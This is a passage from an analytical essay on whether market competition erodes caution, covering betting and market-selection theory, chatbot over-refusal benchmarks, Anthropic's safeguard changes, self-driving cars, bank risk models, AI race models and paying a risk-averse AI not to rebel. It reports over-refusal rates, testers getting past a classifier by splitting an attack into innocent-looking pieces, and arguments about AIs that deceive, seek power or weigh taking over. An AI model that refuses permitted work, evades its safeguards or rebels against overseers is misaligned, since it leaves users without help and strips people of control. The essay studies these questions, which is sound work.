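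Larger errors are less symmetrical, and they hurt optimists more than pessimists. If a pessimist's set of probabilities includes 0.5, neither side of the bet has a favourable worst case, so the pessimist doesn't bet and keeps the original dollar, however much wider the set becomes. An optimist's wealth already shrinks at a belief of 0.7 and collapses at 0.8.

The cost of an error has a simple form, with p as the true chance:

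growth = KL(p, ½) − KL(p, q)

The first term is what a perfectly informed bettor earns at even odds, and the second is the KL divergence between the truth and the belief the bettor acts on. For q = 0.55, that divergence is 0.0051, which is the whole gap between 2.01% and 1.50%.

The cautious bettor in the table never learns. A bettor who instead recalculates a 95% interval after every bet and uses its lower end gives up about 1.92/n in growth on bet n, compared with one who trusts the observed frequency. From bet 100 to bet 10,000, this bettor falls behind by a factor of about 7,000, while a bettor who stayed at 0.55 would fall behind by a factor of more than 10²⁰. A set that shrinks with the data is therefore still a handicap, but a far smaller one than a fixed set.

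Maximizing the logarithm of wealth matters as much as the bettor's beliefs about the odds. A bettor who maximizes expected wealth instead stakes everything each time, because the average return is 20%, and has a 99.4% chance of going broke within ten bets. A worst-case agent with the same objective would do the same, since the average return is still positive when the chance of winning is 0.55.

*Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) describes a model by Dutta and Radner in which a firm that maximizes the expected value of its dividends eventually goes bankrupt. The firm keeps only a limited reserve and pays out the rest, so a long enough run of losses uses up the reserve. Firms with other policies have some chance of lasting forever.

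### When accurate beliefs win

The odds in the table are fixed, as in a casino, but in a market the traders' own bets set the prices. Blume and Easley's 2008 survey works through a case with two possible states, A and B, in each period. Traders buy securities that pay out in one state or the other. They all save the same share of their wealth and have logarithmic utility. The price of the A security is then the average probability that traders assign to A, weighted by their wealth.

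Suppose the true chance of A is 0.6, and two equally rich traders believe it is 0.6 and 0.55 respectively. The price is 0.575. If A happens, the accurate trader's share of the wealth rises to 0.5 × 0.6/0.575, or 52.2%, and if B happens it falls to 47.1%. The wealth shares follow Bayes' rule, just as the probabilities do when Cohen and Hutter's agent reweights its world-models. On average, the logarithm of the ratio of the two traders' wealth moves by 0.0051 per period in favour of the accurate one, as in the casino.

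If no trader's beliefs are correct, the trader whose beliefs have the smallest KL divergence from the truth ends up with all the wealth. QuantEcon's *Heterogeneous Beliefs and Financial Markets* adds that if different beliefs tie exactly, wealth swings back and forth forever. If the true probability is 0.6, a pessimist who believes 0.55 eventually drives out an optimist who believes 0.65, but their divergences differ by only 0.0003 per period, so this would take many thousands of periods. Against an optimist who believes 0.7, the pessimist wins about sixty times faster.

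General theorems came from two works. Sandroni (2000), in *Do Markets Favor Agents able to Make Accurate Predictions?*, proved that among agents who choose their own savings and discount the future equally, those who predict accurately prosper and drive out the rest. Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, extended this to every Pareto-optimal allocation, meaning one in which nobody can gain without someone else losing. When all traders believe in fixed, independent chances, each trader has a survival index

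ln γ − KL(P*, Pᵢ)

where γ is the trader's discount factor, P* the truth and Pᵢ the trader's belief. Any trader whose index is below the highest one vanishes, in the sense that their consumption tends to zero.

Patience can therefore make up for mistaken beliefs. A trader with correct beliefs and a discount factor of 0.95 loses to one who wrongly believes the probability is 0.55 but has a discount factor of 0.96. The index does not include attitudes to risk, whereas in the casino they determine the stake and so the growth rate.

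These results require complete markets, in which traders can bet on every event that affects them. They also assume that the traders live forever, maximize expected utility, and would give up almost anything to avoid consuming nothing. The total supply of goods must stay within fixed limits, or at least not grow or shrink too fast.

In a fast-growing economy, traders' utility functions also affect who wins. Suppose one trader has logarithmic utility and another has utility proportional to the square root of consumption. By the formula in Blume and Easley's survey, 2% growth per period adds about 0.01 to the second trader's index. This is more than the index loses if that trader believes a probability is 0.55 or 0.65 when it is really 0.6, so the second trader wins despite being less accurate. Blume and Easley attribute this to a greater willingness to postpone consumption, and warn against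 interpreting it as a reward for taking risks.

Incomplete markets can reverse the result. In one of Blume and Easley's examples, two savers can buy only one asset, which doubles their money. One knows this, while the other wrongly expects it to triple and therefore saves more. No security lets the accurate saver bet against the optimist, and the accurate saver's share of their joint wealth falls from half to under 2% in ten periods. Blume and Easley admit that the example is contrived, but it shows that accuracy does not guarantee survival when some bets are unavailable.

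### Investors who are averse to ambiguity

In 2008, Scott Condie studied complete markets shared by worst-case investors and expected-utility maximizers who know the true probabilities. He proved that the outcome depends on aggregate risk, which is variation in the total supply of goods from state to state.

Without aggregate risk, worst-case investors can survive by holding a portfolio that pays the same in every state, and they have no effect on prices. With aggregate risk, they vanish if the true probabilities lie in the interior of their uncertainty set. Blume and Easley explain that such an investor has two losing options. Staying fully insured leaves the reward for bearing the aggregate risk to other investors. Taking some of the risk means acting like an expected-utility maximizer with wrong beliefs, namely the worst ones in the set for that portfolio.

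Da Silva (2015), in *Survival and Uncertainty through Variational Preferences*, gives an example with two equally likely states, one rich and one poor. The worst-case investor considers probabilities between one third and two thirds for the poor state. If the economy has 20% more goods in the rich state, the investor acts as if the poor state had a probability of at least 0.545. The investor's consumption then halves relative to a well-informed rival's at least once every 170 periods or so. If the rich state has twice as many goods, the investor acts as if the probability were two thirds, and consumption halves relative to the rival's in about 12 periods. The cautious investor falls behind because it keeps buying insurance that pays out when everybody is poor, and this insurance costs more than its average payout.

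Coverage does not save this investor, whose set contains the truth, because competition depends on how the investor's reward compares with everyone else's.

Da Silva also considers a milder form of caution, in which the investor gives less weight to less plausible models. This resembles the penalty that the reward adversary of Hahami and colleagues incurs for changing the developer's beliefs. If the penalty on less plausible models rises steeply enough relative to the aggregate risk, the worst case is the true model. The investor then survives, but only by making the same choices as someone with correct beliefs.

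Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2015), in *Survival with ambiguity*, found a kind of cautious investor who wins. This investor averages over models instead of taking the minimum, but first passes each model's expected utility through a concave function φ, which makes bad models count for more. Suppose two equally likely models give the future values of 1 and 4, and φ is the square root. The investor then acts as if the bad model had a probability of two thirds. This distortion alone would drive the investor out of the market. But φ also raises the weight on the future as a whole, here by 12.5%, so an investor with a discount factor of 0.8 saves like one with a discount factor of 0.9.

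Whether the extra saving makes up for the distorted beliefs depends on φ. In *Asset Prices, Market Selection and Belief Heterogeneity*, Beker (2016) gives two conditions for this: the investor's ambiguity aversion, −φ″/φ′, must decrease as expected utility rises, and prudence, −φ‴/φ″, must exceed twice the aversion. The square root meets both conditions, with prudence three times the aversion. An exponential φ meets neither, because its aversion is constant and equal to its prudence.

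| Investor | No aggregate risk | Aggregate risk |
|---|---|---|
| Worst-case, with the truth inside the set | can survive, no effect on prices | vanishes |
| Averaging, with constant or increasing aversion | survives, no effect on prices | does not survive |
| Averaging, with decreasing aversion and enough prudence | survives, no effect on prices | survives and drives out expected-utility maximizers |

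The table assumes equal discount factors and rivals with correct beliefs. The averaging investors also have correct beliefs, and face large uncertainty that never goes away. If they can learn which model is true, they survive but no longer influence prices.

The assumption that the rivals have correct beliefs is a strong one. Guerdjikova and Sciubba (2012), in *Survival with Ambiguity*, an earlier version of their work, object that Condie's expected-utility maximizers know the true distribution while the worst-case investors do not. It is then unclear whether the worst-case investors vanish because they are cautious or because they know less. If the rivals are also guessing, the outcome depends on whose guess is worse, and the casino table shows that a modest pessimist can beat a confident optimist by a very large margin.

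### Why AI companies are not investors

In these theorems, wealth moves to the better decision-maker over an unlimited number of periods, but customers choose an AI product after months. If the bettor who stakes 40% and the one who stakes 10% place the same 20 bets, the first will be ahead of the second 42% of the time, despite being almost certain to fall behind in the long run.

The problem is worse if customers look for the best record among many. If 1,000 bettors of each kind place 20 independent bets each, the typical reckless bettor loses about 5%, but about 16 reckless bettors win at least 17 times and multiply their money by 66 or more. A bettor who stakes the ideal 20% can multiply their money by at most 38, even by winning every bet. A customer who picks the richest bettor will therefore almost certainly pick a reckless one. Some economists have argued on similar grounds that overconfident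 traders survive as a group because a few members get lucky. Blume and Easley show that the luck eventually runs out in any finite group, but a buyer of AI systems has no reason to wait that long before choosing.

A trader who ignores a rare disaster can outperform an accurate rival for a long time. In the two-state market, a trader who gives no probability to a disaster that strikes on average once in 1,000 periods gains 0.1% per period on an accurate rival until the disaster comes, and then loses everything. There is a 37% chance that 1,000 periods pass without a disaster, in which case the trader becomes 2.7 times richer relative to the rival.

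The trader at least pays for the mistake, but an AI company may not if the harm falls on people who neither built nor bought the system. Suppose outsiders absorb three quarters of the reckless bettor's losses, so that a 40% stake wins 40% or loses 10%. With a true chance of 0.6, the reckless bettor's wealth grows by 16% per bet, eight times as fast as the wealth of the well-informed bettor who bears all losses. It grows by 7% even with a true chance of 0.4, when the bets lose money overall. Reckless bettors then keep their advantage indefinitely, and if a disaster destroyed the market, no cautious competitor would be left to take over.

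An AI system also doesn't own its earnings. Guerdjikova and Sciubba's cautious investors win by saving more, but a developer decides how much of an AI product's revenue to reinvest, however cautious the product is. A losing AI system also doesn't have to disappear, because its developer can retrain it with a smaller uncertainty set and release it again, or restore the caution after an accident. Blume and Easley leave imitation out of their models because people in well-developed financial markets may learn from one another much more slowly than they trade. Where imitation is faster, they expect behaviour to spread more like an infection. Imitation is probably fast in AI development, because a company can copy a rival's less cautious settings long before its own cautious product runs out of money.

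### Does selection favour less constrained AIs?

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that competition will shape AI systems much as it shapes species. Natural selection operates wherever competing things vary and some spread more than others. This applies to AI systems because companies and armies will adopt, keep and copy the ones that give them an advantage. Hendrycks expects the winners to be systems that automate human roles, deceive people and gain power. Species that behave selfishly towards other species typically have an advantage over altruistic ones, and he expects the same of artificial agents.

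*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, calls traits "selfish" if they expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans, even if the AI intends no harm or has no concept of a human. By this definition, an AI that helps people build a more intelligent but less interpretable successor is selfish, because people end up with less control.

By this definition, a pessimistic agent that defers to a human mentor is about as unselfish as an AI can be. If companies choose systems for the labour they save, each deferral makes this agent less attractive to them. The *Golden Handcuffs* agent, whose mentor would still be taking 70% of the steps after the first million, would have little chance against a system that never defers.

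The economic theorems support only part of Hendrycks's conclusion. In these theorems, boldness is not itself an advantage. An agent that bears its own losses does best with accurate beliefs, and an overconfident one can go broke, so competition also removes some reckless systems. But the theorems don't show that competition removes traits that benefit an AI's owner at other people's expense, which are the traits that concern Hendrycks.

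Boudry and Friederich replied in *The Selfish Machine?* (2024) that the analogy with wild species is misleading. People decide which AI systems to build and copy, so the process is closer to animal domestication, where breeders select for docility. On this view, even a fiercely competitive market might not produce selfish systems if buyers want obedient ones. They agree that AIs that reproduced without human supervision would be dangerous.

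Hendrycks also thinks the outcome is avoidable, and proposes designing AIs' motivations carefully, constraining their actions and building institutions that encourage cooperation. The disagreement is largely about how well people can steer the process. Breeders can select for docility because they see how each animal behaves. Someone buying a pessimistic AI can see every time it asks for help, but cannot see the unprecedented disaster that its caution may have prevented.

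## Have companies reduced caution when it cost them business?

Companies have reduced caution when customers objected, but they have also kept or increased it, and some have restored it after a disaster. As far as outsiders can tell, few commercial AI products use an explicit worst-case rule, so the evidence comes from other safety margins that companies can adjust. These include how readily a chatbot refuses requests, how readily a self-driving car brakes, and how large a loss a bank's risk model predicts.

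### Improvement or a lower setting

Every such margin produces false alarms and misses some dangers. A drop in false alarms is an improvement if missed dangers do not rise, but if it happens because the system now misses more dangers, the company has made the system less cautious.

Suppose a chatbot's safeguard gives each request a danger score and blocks any that score above a threshold. The scores of harmless requests average 0 and those of harmful requests average 2. Both follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1.

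| Safeguard | Harmless requests blocked | Harmful requests missed |
|---|---|---|
| Original, threshold 1 | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| Original, threshold 1.5 | 6.7% | 30.9% |
| Better detector (harmful average 3), threshold 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% |
| Better detector, threshold 2.5 | 0.6% | 30.9% |

The company can move from the first row to the second by changing a setting, without new technology. The third row shows a real improvement. In the last row, the detector is better than the original, but the company has raised the threshold so far that the safeguard misses more than it originally did.

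A standard formula estimates how good the detector is, whatever the threshold:

separation = z(share of harmful requests blocked) − z(share of harmless requests blocked)

Here z(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p. The separation is 2 in the first two rows and 3 in the last two. Real scores may not be normal, so the formula is only a rough guide for actual products.

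### Chatbots that refused harmless questions

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble unsafe ones, and 200 unsafe questions for contrast. Meta's Llama 2 fully refused 38% of the safe questions and partly refused another 22%. For example, it refused to say where to buy a can of coke, apparently because "coke" can also mean cocaine.

After criticism from Röttger and colleagues, among others, Llama 2's developers removed its system prompt, the standing instructions that came with the model. Full refusals of safe questions fell to 14%. The model still did not fully comply with any of the 200 unsafe questions, although its partial refusals of them rose from one to five. That rise is small enough to be chance, so the change looks like an improvement on this test. With only 200 questions, though, the test could easily have missed a true compliance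 rate of up to about 1.5%. Röttger and colleagues think that Llama 2 was reacting to words such as "kill" without taking in the rest of the sentence, in which case much of its caution protected nobody.

The French company Mistral moved toward more caution. Röttger and colleagues reported that its model fully complied with 64% of the unsafe questions. Mistral then offered an alternative version with a protective system prompt, which cut full compliance to 3.5%, but full refusals of safe questions rose from 0.8% to 9.6%.

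A year later, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test, *OR-Bench*. They used a language model to turn harmful requests into harmless ones that still sounded suspicious, then tested 32 models on about 1,000 of the hardest of these and on 600 harmful requests. Models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89. The separations below are calculated from the models' refusal rates.

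| Model | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests accepted | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, March 2023 | 57.4% | 5.3% | 1.4 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, June 2023 | 38.4% | 7.9% | 1.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, January 2024 | 12.7% | 37.9% | 1.4 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, April 2024 | 12.7% | 3.5% | 3.0 |
| GPT-4o, first version | 6.7% | 15.1% | 2.5 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.0% | 0.3% | 1.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 37.7% | 21.3% | 1.1 |
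| Llama 3.1 70B | 3.0% | 30.0% | 2.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 91.0% | 1.9% | 0.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.8% | 3.0% | 2.0 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.7% | 21.3% | 2.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 88.0% | 0.6% | 1.3 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo is the clearest case of a company making a model less cautious. Between March 2023 and January 2024, OpenAI cut the model's refusals of harmless requests by more than three quarters, and its acceptance of harmful ones rose sevenfold. The model could tell harmful requests from harmless ones equally well at both dates, which is what would happen if only its threshold for refusing had changed. Llama 3 differs from Llama 2 in much the same way.

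GPT-4 Turbo refused exactly as many harmless requests as the last GPT-3.5 Turbo but accepted less than a tenth as many harmful ones, so OpenAI knew how to make a model better at telling the two apart. With GPT-4o, OpenAI gave up part of that improvement in exchange for fewer refusals. Llama 3.1 was also much better than Llama 3 at distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones, but it accepted more of the harmful ones.

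Google made Gemini 1.5 Pro more cautious while its main competitors were becoming more permissive. The model refused nine times as many harmless requests as its predecessor and accepted almost no harmful ones.

This test uses harmless requests that several leading models had already refused, so it exaggerates how cautious those models were. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of them but only 9% of the full collection of 80,000. Its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, came out while Cui and colleagues were building the test, so some of its apparent improvement may come from how the requests were selected. The refusal rates also don't show why each developer changed its model.

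### Anthropic's safeguards in 2026

Anthropic's system cards, which describe safety tests of its Claude models, report how often a model refuses harmless requests and how often it responds harmfully to harmful ones. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports that the refusal rate fell from 0.35% for the earlier Opus 4.8 to 0.09%, while the harmful response rate rose from 2.54% to 3.66%. Both changes are larger than the stated margins of error.

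Suppose harmless but sensitive requests outnumber harmful ones by a hundred to one. For every million harmless requests, the new model would wrongly refuse 2,600 fewer and give 112 more harmful responses. Whether that is better overall depends on how harmful those 112 responses are. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to answers about illegal drugs and disordered eating that sometimes gave too much practical detail. The increase could be a side effect of longer answers, so the figures show a trade-off but not that anyone intended it. They also exclude the safeguards that Anthropic runs around the finished product. The difference between the two models was much smaller with the instructions used on Anthropic's consumer website.

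The more deliberate changes concerned Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released in June 2026. Separate classifiers check requests to this model, and when one flags a request, a less capable Claude model answers instead. Anthropic said at launch that it had tuned these safeguards conservatively and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

Anthropic blocked almost all biology requests to Fable 5. In *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company explains that it expected this to frustrate legitimate users, but that misuse could be catastrophic and a more precise classifier would have delayed the release by weeks or months. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI found that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of its biology and cybersecurity questions, and the evaluators behind a test of long tasks found that it refused about 35% of those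 tasks.

In August, Anthropic rewrote the biology classifier's rules and retrained it, which cut the number of switches to the weaker model by about 85%. The company says it verified that the new classifier still generally triggers on harmful requests and on research that could be used for good or harm. It does not report what share of dangerous requests each version missed. The change meets the first half of the test, but the only evidence that it meets the second half is the company's own statement.

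Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, told Axios that users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of these interventions (*Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards*, 2026). Anthropic had already told Axios in June that it was starting out conservative and would refine the safeguards over time, so customer complaints may have hastened a change it planned anyway.

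There is more evidence for cybersecurity. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, reports that the new safeguards blocked far less defensive programming work than those of Fable 5. The classifiers still caught every harmful example in the company's coverage test and resisted an automated attacker about as well as before, so the change was an improvement by these measures.

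Part of the reduction, however, came from a change in what Anthropic counts as dangerous. Fable 5.1 may search source code for security flaws, which Fable 5 was not allowed to do at launch. Anthropic argues that this mostly helps defenders, since attackers often lack the source code. That is plausible, but once a company permits an activity, helping with it no longer counts as a miss. In four sessions, outside testers used a related weakness to obtain a working attack. They split the task into innocent-looking pieces, most of which the rules allowed, and had a weaker model supply what was missing. Anthropic expects that weaker models could do about as well unaided.

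Anthropic kept other restrictions that cost it business. After the August update, requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a weaker model, which made Fable 5 unusable for professional drug development. Fable 5.1 has a wider cybersecurity margin than Opus 5 because it is more capable. Claude Sonnet 5 made the opposite trade-off to GPT-3.5. Anthropic reported in June that it refused malicious programming requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more harmless ones.

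Anthropic kept another restriction despite a public outcry. The company had made Fable 5 give weaker help with developing advanced language models, without telling users. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's apology and its promise to make these interventions visible.

A company also loses less business through caution if it switches customers to a weaker model instead of refusing their requests outright. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the launch, argues that the realistic alternative to Fable with strict safeguards was no Fable at all, which would have left customers with the weaker model all the time. In a false alarm, they lose only the difference between the two models. A company would lose more business from the same caution if it had only one model, or if a rival's best model had no such restrictions.

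### Cars that braked late or drove assertively

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, a pedestrian crossing the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its final report on the accident, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian*, in 2019.

The car's software detected the emergency 1.2 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive. The car did not brake because Uber's engineers had added a feature called "action suppression". IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports that the feature delayed any planned emergency braking by one second, to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. During that second, the car sounded an alert and handed control to the human operator,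 who began to brake only after the car had hit Herzberg.

Hard braking can take about 15 miles an hour off a car's speed in one second, so the delay probably made the collision much worse. Uber had also switched off the emergency braking that Volvo builds into the car. According to the safety board's preliminary report, quoted by KQED, Uber's reason for not letting the computer make emergency stops was "to reduce the potential for erratic vehicle behavior".

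Uber had made its car less cautious. To reduce false alarms, it delayed the car's response to every alarm, including real ones, and relied on the operator to make up for the delay. Cohen and Hutter's agent also hands decisions to a human, but their theory doesn't require the human to take over a moving car within a second. Uber's stated aim was a smoother ride. The car was still in development, and the evidence does not show that Uber made the change to win customers.

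Uber's earlier crash record contained few signs of danger. Its test cars had 37 crashes while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, but Smart Cities Dive notes that they hit something in only two. As with the rare losses discussed in the section on smaller sets, a mostly clean record was weak evidence that the safety margin was wide enough.

Uber restored the caution in the months after the crash. It dropped action suppression, the one-second delay before braking, and let the software brake at full strength (techyes, 2019). Uber said the new system would have braked four seconds before the impact, which implies that Herzberg would have lived. The old software recognized the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact, so removing the delay cannot account for all of that gain, and the new software must also have detected the danger sooner.

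Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, has given a commercial reason for making its cars less cautious. The cars had a reputation for hesitating at junctions and giving way to everyone. In The Wall Street Journal's *Waymo's Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025), Chris Ludwick, a senior director of product management, says that Waymo has been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive", and that this was "really necessary" for expanding in San Francisco. One pedestrian described a Waymo that started to accelerate as soon as he had walked past its front in a crosswalk. KRWG's *Do Waymo self-driving vehicles need way more driving ettiquete?* (2025) also reports abrupt lane changes and illegal U-turns.

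Ludwick also gives a reason unrelated to sales, which is that overly passive cars disrupt traffic. A car that stops without cause can also be a hazard. Some added assertiveness could therefore reduce both kinds of error, though this is hard to argue for an illegal U-turn.

It is unknown whether Waymo's cars missed more dangers once they began driving more assertively. In *Waymo Data Indicates Dramatic Safety Improvements Over Human Drivers*, Pixel Envy finds the company's crash data compelling, particularly on serious injuries, but is baffled that Waymo seems to treat this record as "a cushion for experimentation". In *Robotaxi hooligans*, Sellers contrasts the new driving style with earlier studies by reinsurers that found robotaxis safer than human drivers. Evidence from the cautious years doesn't show how safe the more assertive software is, and neither account gives separate crash rates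 for it.

A passenger can notice a hesitant car on the first ride, but crash rates take a long time to measure. To have a good chance of detecting a 20% rise in one type of crash, Waymo would need to record about 430 of those crashes at the old rate and then drive the same distance again after the change. If that type of crash happens once in a million miles, Waymo would need to drive 430 million miles before the change and 430 million after it.

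EVMagz's *Waymo robotaxis shift to more assertive driving style confirmed by Alphabet unit* links to news that Waymo would file a voluntary software recall over how its robotaxis behaved near school buses. The notice does not connect the problem with the new driving style.

### Banks that measured their own risk

Banks have a longer record, because they have used adjustable risk models for decades. A common measure is value at risk (VaR), the loss that a trading position should exceed on only 5% of days (1% at some banks). A VaR limit stops traders from taking more risk once the model's estimate reaches the limit.

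In January 2012, a unit of JPMorgan Chase exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit four days in a row because a trader later nicknamed the "London Whale" had built up enormous positions in credit derivatives. According to the case study *JPMorgan Chase London Whale C*, the unit responded by switching to a new VaR model on 30 January, which immediately cut its estimated risk by about half. The positions later lost about $6 billion.

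The test fits VaR well, since anyone can count how often losses exceed the estimate. Losses exceed a correct 5% VaR on about 12 of 250 trading days. If the old model was right and daily results follow a normal distribution, losses would exceed half of its VaR on about 51 days. So the new model removed the alarms about the limit, but losses would exceed its estimate on roughly four times as many days.

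Some of this was a mistake. Treasury & Risk's *Spreadsheet Snags* (2013) describes the bank's own report, which found that a formula error in a spreadsheet had lowered the VaR. The risk committee had approved the model, and according to CFO, some of the unit's risk managers did not feel independent enough to challenge its practices. By halving the estimate, the error solved the traders' problem with the limit. If it had doubled the estimate instead, the traders could not have worked, and someone would probably have looked for the error at once.

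Insider Monkey's *JPMorgan Chase & Co. (JPM)*, a summary of a US Senate investigation, notes that another of the bank's risk models had indicated possible losses of $6.3 billion. JPMorgan went back to the old VaR model after it discovered faults in the new one. It changed models again later in 2012, when another division took over most of the positions. Better Markets' *JPMorgan Switches Risk Model Again After Whale Loss* quotes a Bloomberg report that this change lowered the estimated risk by 24%. Only a comparison with later losses could show whether the lower estimate was less accurate.

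A single bank's failure could be bad luck. Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2022), in *The Limits of Model‐Based Regulation*, looked for a pattern in data on individual loans in Germany, where regulators had begun to let banks use their own models to calculate how much capital they must hold against losses. A bank that reports less risk can hold less capital and lend more. In a 2016 version of the work, they found that banks systematically underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. On 10,000 loans, that is 50 to 100 more defaults than the models predicted.

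Behn and colleagues found that banks understated risk more when they gained more from doing so. Honest errors, such as basing the models on data from unusually good years, could also produce estimates that are too low, but they would not easily explain this pattern on their own. Behn and colleagues also found that the new rules benefited large banks at the expense of smaller ones.

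## What would stop a developer from narrowing the set?

Whoever runs a pessimistic agent can usually make it bolder by changing one number, such as the radius or Cohen and Hutter's β. In the hundred-trial example at the start, moving from 99% to 95% confidence was enough to make the agent take the new action. The change needs no new data, and customers notice only that the product hesitates less. When the caution comes from training, as in conservative Q-learning, the developer has to retrain the agent, but that usually costs far less than building it did. So the developer needs a reason to keep the agent cautious, especially when a rival has made its own agent bolder.

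### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models n teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and C, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the enmity between teams. At e = 1, a team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When C is large, capability affects who wins more than skimping on safety does.

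Suppose first that nobody knows any team's capability, including their own. Cutting safety by a small amount ε raises a team's chance of winning by ε/C, and winning instead of losing is worth s·e. The cut also adds a risk of ε in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The two effects balance when

s = C / (n·e)

or at full safety if this exceeds 1.

If all teams know each other's capabilities, safety depends on the leader's margin Δ over the second team. To overtake a leader with safety level s, the second team would have to choose a safety level of s − Δ, and winning would then be worth s − Δ. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team therefore has no reason to overtake as long as s is at most Δ/e, so the leader chooses s = Δ/e, which means taking no precautions if it has no margin.

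In a third version, each team knows only its own capability, and the weaker teams take the larger risks. The formulas give these chances of disaster for C = 2:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

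More rivals, more enmity and more information all tend to raise the risk. But when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a great deal, extra teams can lower the risk by making it less likely that a weak, reckless team wins. With C = 5 and e = 0.5, for example, the risk is 3% for two teams and 1.3% for five.

The most capable team wins in every cell of the table, as it would if all the teams took full precautions. The teams give up safety without any of them improving its position, which is the best argument in the model for a rule that binds them all.

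*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) warns that commercial incentives can spur such a race to the bottom. Anthropic, which Amodei runs, later delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. He called the delay very substantial in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). A company three months ahead would lose about half its lead. OpenAI also paused training of its most capable models in September (Parekh, 2026, *AI*). These delays suggest that the race model, which predicts almost no precautions from closely matched, hostile rivals, overstates the pressure on these companies, or at least the enmity between them.

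The model also assumes that safety always slows a team down. A reader commenting under *ai arms race* on the forum LessWrong objects that a system may have to be safe in some respects to work at all. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, claims that responsible practices attract staff, and sometimes customers, which pushes rivals to adopt the same practices. The model can accommodate both points. If each unit of safety reduces speed by only half a unit, the effect is the same as doubling C. For five hostile teams that know only their own capabilities, this cuts the risk from 67% to 33%.

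Han, Pereira, Santos and Lenaerts (2020), in *To Regulate or Not*, found that whether regulation helps also depends on the length of the race. When teams can reach dominance soon, those that ignore precautions win and leave society worse off, so regulation may be needed. When dominance is far off, society does better under some conditions if teams take some risks, so enforcing precautions everywhere could do harm.

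### Caution about the AI's own money

*Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), from the research group Forethought, proposes a kind of caution that customers might hardly notice. Developers would train an AI to get less and less value from each extra dollar under its own control. Its utility from a wealth of w dollars would be roughly

u(w) = 1 − exp(−αw)

where α sets how risk-averse it is. With α = 0.01, half a chance of $100 is worth about $38 to the AI, so it prefers $40 for certain.

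The aim is to make rebellion unattractive to an AI with the wrong goals. Suppose such an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the world, and that there is a 51% chance people will honour a promise to pay it for cooperating. Its utility is at most 1, so rebellion is worth at most 0.5. A promise of x dollars is worth 0.51 × (1 − exp(−0.01x)), which passes 0.5 when x is about $394. At a discount rate of 10% a year, that comes to around ten cents a day. An AI that valued every dollar equally, with the same 51% trust in the promise, would have to be promised about 98% of the universe.

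Risk aversion differs from worst-case planning. A worst-case agent that knew the odds would take a 50% chance of $100 over a sure $40, but the risk-averse AI would still refuse. The mathematics is similar, though, because the $38 comes from −(1/α) · log(average of exp(−αw)), which is Hahami and colleagues' formula for pessimistic rewards with c = 1/α. The risk-averse AI acts as if an adversary could accept a penalty to shift the odds against it, but only the odds on its own wealth.

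A suitable payment rule can keep that caution from affecting the AI's work for a customer. Suppose the AI is paid −100 · ln(1 − R/2) dollars, where R is the quality of its work from 0 to 1. It earns about $29 when R is 0.5 and $69 when R is 1, and its utility is R/2. It therefore maximizes the expected quality of its work, which is what a risk-neutral customer would want. *Risk-Averse AIs* compares this with hedge funds, which design bonuses so that traders who are careful with their own money will take risks with the fund's.

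A developer in a race would gain little by lowering α, because customers would see the same behaviour and the AI would cost more to keep loyal. If α were ten thousand times smaller, the payment promised to the AI would have to be worth $3.94 million, or about $1,000 a day. A developer could still skip the scheme to avoid the extra training and the payments to the AI.

Whether the AI would stay both safe and useful is less certain. If it thinks rebellion has a 52% chance of succeeding and cooperation a 51% chance of being paid, no sum is enough to make it cooperate. The AI can also be too cautious. If α is above about 0.07, it would rather take a 99% chance of stealing $10 than cooperate for a 51% chance of $394. Nobody can safely train an AI on real opportunities to take over the world, so the method relies on caution learned from small gambles carrying over to enormous ones. *Risk-Averse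 AIs* reports early experiments on language models in which this caution carried over substantially but imperfectly.

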